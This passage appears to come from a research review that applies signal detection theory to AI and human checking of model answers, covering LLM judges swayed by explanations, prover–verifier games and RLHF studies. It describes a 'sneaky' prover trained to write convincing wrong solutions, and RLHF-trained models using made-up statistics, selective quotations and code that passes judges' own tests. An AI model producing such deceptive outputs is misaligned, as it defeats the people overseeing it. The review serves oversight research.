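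The intervals for c exclude zero and those for d′ include it. The d′ intervals don't rule out a real change in discrimination, since a gain of 0.2 would be large for judges whose average d′ is only about 0.6. When the judges had to answer the questions themselves, they got only 52% right on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of 1.6 without explanations. The smallest judge, Qwen3-VL-2B, could barely tell them apart, with a d′ of 0.16. Without an explanation, it rejected most answers, including 67% of the wrong ones and 61% of the correct ones. With a plain justification, it accepted most answers and discriminated about as poorly, rejecting 27% of the wrong ones and 24% of the correct ones.

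Deliberate persuasion did not make the explanations more likely to get wrong answers accepted. Three models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques contained, and the ratings did not correlate with how much each technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats lowered it by 15 points, a dense recital of information by 14, and an appeal to positive emotions by 9.

The mismatched text, which explained something else, produced the largest change. It raised the rejection of wrong answers from 42% to almost 75%, but d′ hardly changed, and judges now rejected more than half of the correct answers. Counting only caught errors would make it seem sensible to attach an irrelevant explanation to every answer. Accuracy would be misleading too. On the main set, the mean rates imply that it rose from 58% to 61%, because judges who had been too ready to accept answers became too ready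 to reject them.

### A lower threshold or stronger evidence

Cai and colleagues describe plausible text as lowering the judge's threshold for accepting an answer. The change in c alone cannot establish this, because in the bell-curve model, lowering the threshold by 0.4 produces exactly the same H and F as raising the means of both curves by 0.4. An explanation may therefore make correct and wrong answers look more convincing by the same amount, without changing the judge's threshold.

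The controls favour this second description. Text that supports the answer moved c toward acceptance, generic text hardly moved it, and text about something else moved it far toward rejection. The four-step verdicts also support this description. Among wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw them alone, 23% became "definitely correct" with a plausible explanation, against 7% with the vacuous text. A slightly lower threshold would mostly move borderline answers by one step. The distinction matters little to someone who runs such a judge, because either way the judge accepts more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

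Explanations may not push judges toward acceptance in every setting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that models overseeing recommendations reject more when they see a longer record of the work, because it gives them more steps to doubt. Under this hypothesis, part of the increase in rejections would come from excerpts that do not show which option they describe. The mismatched text in JUPE is an extreme case of this problem.

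### Judges that departed from the average

All three plausible texts moved c toward acceptance in twelve of the fourteen judges. The shift was much larger in the open models, where a plain justification lowered c by 0.28 to 1.01, than in the proprietary ones, where it never exceeded 0.19.

Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by 0.11 or 0.12, with each plausible text and with the vacuous text, so the content of an explanation evidently had little influence on it. Its reaction to the mismatched text was also the smallest of the fourteen. The other exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, caught 37 of the 96 wrong answers with a plain justification, compared with 27 without one, and accepted 70 of the 84 correct answers instead of 65. A threshold shift alone cannot increase both counts, and Luna's d′ rose by 0.50.

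It is unclear why explanations would help Luna in particular. The vacuous text, which contains no information about the answer, raised its d′ by 0.29. All these gains are measured against Luna's score without explanations, so if that score was low by chance, every plausible text would seem to help. On a second set of images, Luna behaved more like the other judges and caught slightly fewer errors with explanations.

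With a chain of thought, Gemma 3-27B rejected 31 wrong answers instead of 39, but accepted 76 correct answers instead of 56. Its right verdicts therefore rose from 95 to 107 out of 180, or from 53% to 59%. Cai and colleagues correctly use this judge to illustrate that accuracy can hide a loss in error detection, but a threshold shift alone doesn't explain the improvement. A judge that kept Gemma's original d′ of 0.19 and became as lenient as Gemma did would have lost about 2 points of accuracy. Gemma's d′ rose to 0.85, so on these figures it became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

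That gain is somewhat suspect because it is the largest of 42 changes (fourteen judges, three plausible texts each). With so few answers, the standard error of a change in one judge's d′ is roughly 0.3 if the two conditions are treated as independent. The averages over judges are more reliable than any single judge's result.

### Other images and easier questions

The second set of images shows everyday scenes. Twelve of the judges saw 120 questions about them, each once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. They told correct answers from wrong ones much better than on the main set. Without explanations, they rejected 73.0% of wrong answers and 13.7% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. With a plain justification, these rates fell to 57.5% and 4.0%. Calculated from the mean rates, d′ again rose a little and c fell by about 0.5, slightly more than on the main set, so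 better discrimination did not come with a smaller shift in these judges. When the experimenters also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the judges rejected even fewer wrong answers, 50.3%. The box appeared whether or not the answer was correct, so judges could not use it to check the answer.

Another test used 70 easy questions, and the judges could answer 93% of them correctly on their own. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each. Persuasive arguments lowered the judges' rejection rate from 84% to 77%, so explanations can mislead judges even about things they know. But the test included no correct answers, so the drop may again come from judges becoming more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

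The effect was larger when the explanation and the answer formed a single response, as they usually do in a chatbot's reply. Six open judges then raised their average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the explanation and answer were in separate fields. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the effect only slightly. The proprietary judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so models that reason at length may respond differently.

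### The same rates on other test sets

The small fall in accuracy depends on the proportion of correct answers, which is 47% in the main set. The following figures come from putting the mean rates into the pooled-accuracy formula from lie-detection research; Cai and colleagues did not calculate them.

| Correct answers in the set | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with plain justification |
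|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.8% | 35.5% |
| 47% (the main set) | 58.4% | 56.6% |
| 90% | 73.3% | 81.6% |

A plain justification lowers the judges' accuracy by 12.7 points on wrong answers and raises it by 10.7 points on correct ones. If 90% of the answers were correct, explanations would appear to raise accuracy by about 8 points overall. If only 10% were correct, they would appear to lower it by about 10. The two effects cancel when the share of correct answers is 12.7 / (12.7 + 10.7), or about 54%. Two research teams with the same judges and the same kind of explanation could therefore publish opposite conclusions just because one tested a more capable model's answers.

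The calculation assumes that H and F stay the same as the mix changes. This assumption is safer here than for people, because a model that judges every answer in a separate session can't learn from experience how often a system is wrong. But the few mistakes of a very accurate system may be harder to spot than those of GPT-5.4 mini, which would make F higher than in the experiment.

Developers also use judges to score other models, taking the share of accepted answers as an estimate of how often a model is right. On the main set, this estimate would be 67% without explanations and 78% with plain justifications, but the true figure is 47%. Cai and colleagues warn of such inflation. The direction of the error also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers give underestimates of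 75% and 86%, so explanations would bring the estimate closer to the truth.

### Prompts meant to restore caution

If explanations mainly make judges more willing to accept answers, an instruction to be stricter should offset that effect. The experimenters tested different one-sentence instructions in the prompts of ten judges who were reading persuasive arguments. An instruction to be conservative in accepting the answer worked best, raising the share of wrong answers rejected from 24.4% to 30.4%. This was still well below the 40.2% that these judges rejected without explanations. An instruction to work out their own answer first raised the share to 27.5%. Warnings that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive had almost no effect on average.

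Cai and colleagues report that the two better instructions also increased acceptance of correct answers, by 11% and 12%, compared with showing judges no explanation. But judges given the conservative instruction accepted fewer correct answers than judges who saw the same arguments without it (85.7% versus 88.7%). Based on the mean rates, this instruction raised c by about 0.16 and left d′ nearly unchanged, undoing roughly a third of the shift in c that the arguments had caused.

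The instruction to be conservative affected individual judges very differently. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate from 26% to 48% for wrong answers and from 10% to 25% for correct ones. InternVL3.5-8B, another small open model, caught slightly fewer errors with the instruction. Anyone relying on such an instruction would need to test it on their particular judge, with both correct and wrong answers.

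### Whether the theory describes language models

This analysis assumes that d′ and c mean the same thing for a language model as for a person listening for a tone. Psychologists have long tested these measures on people by varying the signal and the rewards, but researchers have only begun to run such tests on language models.

JUPE provides some support for the theory. Calculated from the mean rates, d′ stays between 0.54 and 0.63 in all six conditions, while c ranges from −0.88 with a chain of thought to +0.38 with mismatched text. The theory predicts this pattern if the texts move only the threshold, or both curves together. The experimenters also gave eleven judges blank images, which removed most of the evidence, and d′ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and text. The judges also became stricter, which is reasonable when they can't see the picture.

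In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran a preregistered test of a different manipulation, temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Temperature changes how the model turns its internal scores into choices but not the scores themselves, so it might work like the rewards in a human experiment. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. A correct answer counted as the signal, and the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer measured the strength of evidence. If temperature only moves a threshold, c should change and the area under the ROC curve should stay constant.

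As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, c moved toward caution, as predicted, but the area grew by 0.07 to 0.15, well above the maximum of 0.016 set in the plan. The models did not become more knowledgeable, and one fell from 59% correct answers to 34%. Cacioli attributes the larger area to temperature spreading out the probabilities. Cacioli also points out that changing the temperature is not equivalent to changing the rewards, because a model may give a different answer at another temperature, while a listener hears the same tone whatever the reward. The result shows that changing the temperature does more than move the threshold, and leaves open how a model behaves when it judges fixed answers.

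Cacioli also found that the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. When the spreads differ in this way, lowering the threshold raises z(H) only s times as much as z(F), where s is the spread for wrong answers divided by the spread for correct ones. d′ therefore falls even if discrimination stays the same. Cacioli's values of s ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. If s were 0.6 in JUPE, the move from mismatched text to a plain justification would have lowered d′ by almost 0.5. The mean rates give d′ values of 0.56 and 0.61, which show no such drop, although averaging over fourteen judges could hide one in some of them. The four-step verdicts would allow a proper check for each judge.

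Cacioli also found that a model typically assigned its own wrong answers at least as much probability as the correct answers, and assigned randomly chosen wrong answers much less. This may be why GPT-5.4 mini caught so few of its own mistakes in JUPE. Prompts for more or less caution did not shift c in steps. The conservative prompt made the two chat models refuse about 8% to 11% of questions and slightly reduced their sensitivity. The models are small by current standards. The automatic scoring also missed about 30% of correct answers in a human spot-check, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

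*Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses another method, which gives each question its own evidence score. Researchers can then plot the share of "yes" responses against that score. The steepness of the curve corresponds to d′, and the score at which responses change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" corresponds to c. This gives researchers a second estimate of each measure to compare with the first.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) manipulated the base rate, as psychologists do with people. Six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants, judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Some prompts stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. In theory, this should change c but not d′. Laubrock reports that this held approximately, with c moving in 48 of 72 comparisons. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies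 the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, so an ideal judge would shift its own odds by the same factor. Base models shifted theirs too little, much as people do, and most post-trained models shifted theirs too much. A developer who tells a judge how many answers are wrong therefore can't assume that it will adopt the right threshold.

Thresholds cannot explain all of the same study's results. Many of the models had a d′ below zero, which means that they judged human texts to be more AI-like than AI texts. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −0.81 on short chat messages after post-training. A threshold can hide a judge's ability to discriminate, but it can't reverse which texts seem more AI-like. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, so those states did contain the information needed to tell them apart. Pilot work for the study also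 found hidden ability in Claude Opus 4.6. It labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI-written, yet its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt.

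## People checking solutions from models trained to convince

Cai and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the text shown with them. Developers more often change the model that writes the answers. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Incorrect answers can also earn high ratings if they look correct, so the training might make the model's mistakes harder to catch.

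Two studies from 2024 tested how training a model affects people's ability to check its solutions. In one, people became worse at checking after the model was rewarded only for correct answers, and a different kind of training avoided most of this decline. In the other, people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained for approval. Neither study reports both H and F, and in both the judges saw different solutions before and after training.

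### How training changes the test items

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Of its 50 wrong answers, 30 contain a blatant mistake, which judges catch 90% of the time, and 20 contain a subtle one, which they catch 40% of the time. The judges accept 80% of correct answers. Further training removes all the blatant mistakes, so the model gets 80 answers right and makes only the 20 subtle mistakes. The judges' rates for each kind of answer stay the same.

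| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (H) | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 30% | 60% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| c | −0.16 | −0.55 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 15 | 12 |

The judges haven't changed, and fewer wrong answers get past them because the model makes fewer mistakes. Yet d′ falls by more than half, and c shifts as if the judges had become more trusting. Testing equal numbers of correct and wrong answers would not prevent this, since the false-alarm rate F would still double. d′ always depends on both the judge and the particular set of items.

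The choice of questions can even make d′ negative. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers deliberately used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants who saw a model's answer without explanation or sources agreed with 67.2% of the correct answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. Those rates give a d′ of −0.33 and a c of −0.61. The researchers attribute the reversal to their choice of questions and do not expect it to generalise.

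### The prover–verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied solutions to grade-school maths problems. They call a solution legible if people can easily check it. They trained two models from the GPT-4 family against each other. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover.

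The prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong ones that do. In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then the prover learns to convince that verifier in both roles. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the training data for the next round's verifier, so a trick that worked in one round tends to stop working later.

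In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The helpful prover correctly calculates that Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover also gets 9 for Shawna but gives five times 9 as 36. By the third round, its arithmetic is correct, but it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three and gets 75 for the father. To catch the second mistake, a reader has to go back to the question.

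The game is meant to make solutions checkable for people too, even though no person takes part in the training. Kirchner and colleagues compared the result with a prover rewarded only for correct final answers. That prover solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, included several attempts at each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible.

### The human test

In the main test, 75 contractors judged solutions from the initial model, from two stages of the correctness-only prover, and from the helpful prover after each round. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. If time ran out, they had to guess from what they had read. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the model. Kirchner and colleagues paid for completed work, did not tell the contractors whether they had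 judged correctly, and limited each to four hours. They dropped four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

The contractors became slower and less accurate as the correctness-only prover's training went on. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on its highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they checked its solutions about as well as those of the initial model, which solved far fewer problems. The game therefore preserved legibility as the model improved, but did not increase it.

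The only evidence on the sneaky prover comes from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors spotted a fairly large share of its wrong solutions, but that share fell over the rounds. They judged the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Because the sneaky prover's job is to produce wrong solutions, accuracy on them is essentially 1 − F, so the share would also have fallen if the contractors had become more trusting.

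For the main test, Kirchner and colleagues published graphs of overall accuracy but not the separate shares of correct and wrong solutions that judges accepted, which are needed to calculate d′ and c. The solutions were split evenly between correct and wrong, so the differences in accuracy cannot have come from differences in the share of wrong solutions.

A change of threshold alone could have produced the extra errors, but it would have to be extreme. Suppose errors doubled from 15% to 30%. For judges with a neutral threshold, d′ would have fallen from about 2.1 to 1.0. If d′ had stayed at 2.1, the judges would have had to accept 99% of the correct solutions and 59% of the wrong ones, or 41% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The second pattern is possible, since people may reject whatever they cannot follow in 45 seconds. But a loss of discrimination is a more likely explanation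 for at least most of the decline in accuracy.

It is also unclear how much of that loss came from the judges' mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues told the contractors to evaluate the whole solution, but their automatic grader checks only the final answer. If the contractors were scored against the grader, one who rejected a garbled derivation that happened to end in the right number would be marked wrong. Such cases would lower H more for the correctness-only prover than for the others.

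A harder mix of problems may also account for part of the decline in the contractors' accuracy, which was largest on problems that the model could not solve reliably. Kirchner and colleagues took up to one correct and one wrong solution per problem from each version of the model, and excluded problems that yielded only one kind. In each round, the model's 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong on about a third of the problems. As a model improves, it solves the easy problems every time, so these drop out and the remaining problems are harder on average.

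Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, address a different drawback of the game, which is that it lowers accuracy. They report that Kirchner and colleagues' prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee first train one model to solve problems, then a second to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answer. In their test with small, older models, the solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their own version of the original game reached 22.3%.

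This design would also allow a much cleaner human test. If judges saw the same answers in original and rewritten form, the same answers would be wrong in both, so any change in d′ would come from the writing. Kim and Lee did not run this test. They observe only that the rewritten solutions were generally shorter and more structured.

### Models trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training for approval makes a model more misleading even when nobody intends it to. They used two tasks, with 7-billion-parameter models that are small by current standards.

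In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) on average, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version against a reward model that imitated human verdicts on such arguments, and another against a general reward model trained on public votes on chatbot replies. In the programming task, the model wrote code for an algorithmic problem. They rewarded it if the code passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

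The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and access to the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Judges rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and no judge saw the same question twice.

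| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly changed, but error rates rose for 71% of the readers under one reward, 76% under the other, and 90% of the programmers. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

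The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which solves much of the problem of changing items. The question-answering task had only two options, so two wrong answers to the same question must be identical, and only the argument differed. But in the programming task, two wrong programs can contain different bugs.

### Less discrimination or more trust

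Wen and colleagues do not report the share of correct outputs that judges accepted, but their other figures make it possible to estimate it. If p is the share of correct outputs,

approval = pH + (1 − p)F

error rate = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2pH − p, and adding them gives p + 2(1 − p)F. If p stays the same during training, then

change in H = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2p

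change in F = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2(1 − p)

About 50% of the answers to the questions and about 35% of the programs were correct. Based on these shares, H fell by about 10 points and F rose by 22 for the questions with the task-specific reward. With the general reward, H rose by 2 points and F by 17. In the programming task, H hardly changed and F rose by 22. A small change in correctness during training would make little difference to these results.

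To calculate d′ and c, we also need the rates before training. The published F before training covers only questions that both versions got wrong, and the following estimates assume that it holds for all wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues did not calculate any of these figures.

| Task and reward | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 55% → 46% | 41% → 63% | 0.36 → −0.43 | +0.05 → −0.11 |
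| Questions, general reward | 65% → 67% | 47% → 64% | 0.47 → 0.10 | −0.15 → −0.39 |
| Programming | 66% → 65% | 30% → 52% | 0.94 → 0.35 | +0.07 → −0.22 |

The estimates of F after training are within 7 points of the published ones, about as close as can be expected when the two sets cover different outputs. In all three comparisons, d′ falls a good deal and c moves toward acceptance. Taken at face value, these changes mean that the judges became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and more inclined to accept answers.

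But c could shift without any change in the judges. If wrong outputs become more convincing while correct ones and the judges' threshold stay the same, z(F) rises and z(H) does not change. d′ then falls by as much as z(F) rises, and c falls by half as much. The programming task fits this pattern exactly, with d′ falling by 0.58 and c by 0.29. The same people judged both kinds of output without knowing which was which, so they had no obvious reason to apply a different threshold to each. More convincing mistakes are the simplest explanation, and Wen and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

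The result for the task-specific reward is even harder to explain by trust. If about half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything or flips a coin will be wrong about 50% of the time. These judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, so incorrect answers must have looked better to them than correct ones.

Wen and colleagues could check these estimates directly. Their sample included 200 questions, half of which the model answered correctly both before and after training and half of which it answered incorrectly both times. The check needs the approval rates for the correct half, which are missing. The five-step ratings would also yield an ROC curve, but the published confidence distributions cover only wrong outputs.

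The judges' comments suggest why the mistakes became more convincing. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, in one case arguing for option A at the start and B at the end. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and included made-up statistics or selective quotations that the judges found persuasive. Wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the judges' own tests. One passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the pre-RLHF version failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

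For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct, and had people judge them on 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than after training for approval. But in the question-answering task, these models' arguments were generally unconvincing and often left judges unsure, which counted as disapproval. Low acceptance of wrong answers therefore doesn't show that people could check the outputs well, because unconvincing arguments also lower acceptance of correct answers. The result may not contradict Kirchner and colleagues, who found that rewarding only correct answers made solutions harder to check.

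### Objections to the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training code produced much of the effect. The code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so the model could learn only to sound right. In the programming task, the training code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases.

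Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward. Under the original conditions, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. With the full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation.

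The critique did not include a new human test, and it does not dispute that people checked these outputs badly. A model that cannot know the answer will write much the same kind of argument whether it is right or wrong. The argument then does not help judges tell whether the answer is correct, and they have to rely on a passage that few people could read properly in three minutes, so a d′ near zero would be expected. The human results are therefore good evidence that people can lose nearly all ability to check a model's answers, but weak evidence that normal RLHF causes this.

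### Human checking studies since 2024

Later experiments have mostly varied how an answer looks instead of training a new model, which avoids the problem of changing items, but many still measure one of the two rates poorly. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), each participant checked ten solutions, nine of them wrong, so that a session of 20 to 30 minutes could cover nine types of error. Because each participant judged only one correct solution, an interface that merely made people more suspicious would look like a clear improvement.

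*HoT* (2025) tested a format that highlights the facts an answer relies on, using equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. With highlights, participants took nearly 25% less time and accepted more of the correct answers (84%) than without them. The paper estimates that highlighting would improve people's accuracy over a full dataset because models are right more often than wrong. By the same reasoning, highlighting could lower accuracy on a set where most answers are wrong.

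*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of a model's responses. When the response was correct, an estimated 72% of participants judged it correctly if it was short, 81% if it was medium and 80% if it was long, though the 95% interval for short responses is 53% to 85%. At every length, participants judged correct responses much more accurately than wrong ones, so they tended to accept responses.

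Higher accuracy only on wrong answers is just as ambiguous. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than others when the model's guess was wrong. This result came from an exploratory analysis, and greater doubt about the model would be enough to produce it, even if participants were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

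In a small study in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 people were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only an answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. This difference could easily be chance, since there were only 306 responses in total. Three AI models judged the same 40 items, and their average accuracy rose from 55% to 85% when they saw the justification. Researchers who used these AI judges to predict which justifications would help people would have been badly misled.

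## People accepting or overriding AI advice in ten datasets

In many jobs, the person checking an AI system's answer could also answer the question alone. For example, a dermatologist who thinks a mole is harmless may learn that an AI has classified it as cancer, and must then decide whether to change the diagnosis. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection theory to such decisions, reanalysing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets. Four datasets come from medicine (skin cancer and colonoscopy) and three from online reviews. The other three concern deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. Most of the AI advisers were specialised classifiers, and only the headline study used a chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5.

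Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI answer independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They simulated this procedure, which the original experiments did not use, by pairing answers that people had given without advice. Real tiebreakers would know that they were seeing only disputed cases, and might behave differently.

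The simulated procedure was more accurate than the AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain ranged from 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for hotel reviews. However, the procedure needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

### Counting only disagreements

Langer and colleagues proposed analysing advice this way. They also extended the approach to unfair outputs, for which researchers must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs are errors.

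Berger and colleagues use H for the rate at which people adopt correct advice and F for the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. They calculate both rates only from cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. A positive c therefore means that people are reluctant to give up their own answer for the AI's.

The restriction follows *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. If the two already agree, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point and describes two measures common in this field, relative AI reliance (H in this report) and relative self-reliance (1 − F).

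Leaving out cases where the person and the AI agreed changes c substantially. The AI was right in 77% of all cases. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21%, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so the two agreed on the right answer in 56% and on a wrong one in 10%. After a disagreement, advised people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. If they always kept an answer that the AI shared, they would end up with the AI's answer in about 82% of the cases where it was right and 55% of those where it was wrong. This gives a c of −0.52 over all cases, clearly leaning toward acceptance, compared with +0.63 over disagreements alone, clearly leaning toward rejection. The JUPE experiment counted all answers, so its values of c are not comparable with those for disagreements.

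### Similar sensitivity, different thresholds

The following d′ and c are rough calculations from the average rates, which Berger and colleagues did not convert themselves.

| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with a correct AI (H) | Rejects a wrong AI (1 − F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| A second person who has not seen it | 71% | 47% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

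Advised people side with the AI in 34% of disagreements when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, so d′ is z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.412 − (−0.842) = 0.43. For tiebreakers, the rates are 71% and 53%, so d′ is z(0.71) − z(0.53) = 0.553 − 0.075 = 0.48. By these figures, tiebreakers separate correct from wrong AI answers hardly better than advised people do, but they side with the AI much more often. This increases the number of right answers because the AI is right in 21 of every 34 disagreements. Per 100 cases, tiebreakers gain about 7.8 right answers over advised people when the AI is right and lose about 4.3 when it is wrong, a net gain of 3.5. The published gain of 4.45 points is somewhat higher because the average rates do not give every disagreement equal weight.

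Berger and colleagues argue that tiebreakers do better because advised people cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice well enough and take too little of it. Their abstract mentions only the poor discrimination, but on the pooled averages, taking too little advice accounts for nearly the whole gap. Advised people settle about 52% of disagreements correctly, and tiebreakers about 62%. If advised people kept their d′ of 0.43 but adopted the tiebreakers' c, they would get about 61% right. If they kept their own c, their d′ would have to rise to about 1.05 to match the tiebreakers. Poor discrimination limits the tiebreakers almost as much as it limits advised people.

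A person who always accepted the AI's answer would get 62% of the disagreements right too, so on these averages, the procedure with a tiebreaker is about as accurate as the AI alone. The comparison varies between datasets. The tiebreaker narrowed the gap in datasets where advised people did worse than the AI and increased their advantage where they did better.

The similarity in d′ is less certain than the difference in c. Berger and colleagues also report that, compared with unaided people, their procedure was right 15.9 points more often when the AI was right and 17.2 points less often when it was wrong. These changes can only come from tiebreakers overruling the first person. Dividing them by the frequency of disagreement implies that tiebreakers sided with a correct AI about 58% of the time and with a wrong one about 30% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. The same calculation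 gives advised people a d′ of about 0.5, again assuming that they never abandoned an answer the AI shared. Tiebreakers may therefore discriminate somewhat better than advised people, but c is about 0.9 higher for advised people by either calculation.

### When more advice would be enough

Berger and colleagues built a simple model to find out which problem matters more in a given setting. Let q be the share of cases that people get right unaided, and p the share that the AI gets right. If their errors are independent,

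accuracy with advice = qp + q(1 − p)(1 − F) + (1 − q)pH

accuracy with a tiebreaker = qp + q(1 − p)q + (1 − q)pq

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right at first, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. The tiebreaker has no information about the dispute and is right with probability q in both kinds of disagreement, so q replaces both 1 − F and H.

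An ideal tiebreaker therefore has a c of 0 and a d′ of 2z(q), and an advised person with a neutral threshold needs the same d′ to be as accurate. In the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time on their own, so the required d′ is about 2.35. In the hotel reviews, where they had to spot fakes, they were right only 51% of the time, so it is about 0.05. The AI was right about 87% of the hotel reviews, so people could have matched or beaten the tiebreaker just by accepting the AI's advice more often. For the book reviews, Berger and colleagues conclude that people could have done this only with a large increase in discrimination.

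The actual tiebreakers never saw the AI's answers, so their c of −0.31 doesn't mean that they trusted it. It probably arises because some cases are difficult for both people and the AI, which makes a second person more likely to make the same mistake when the AI is wrong.

The model correctly predicted whether advice or the tiebreaker would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the model's H and F values came from the same decisions whose accuracy it predicted.

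### How direct the evidence is

In six of the ten datasets, the same people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could see who changed their answer. But not every change is due to the advice. In the colonoscopy study, endoscopists diagnosed the same videos again at least two weeks later, and some would have changed their diagnoses anyway.

In the other four datasets, one group received advice and another did not, and Berger and colleagues inferred adoption from the difference between the groups' answers. If 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI about a case and 28% of the advised group did, they would count 12 of every 40 dissenters, or 30%, as having adopted the advice. If everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, Berger and colleagues set the adoption rate to zero, as if nobody had taken the advice. This lowers H and F and raises c.

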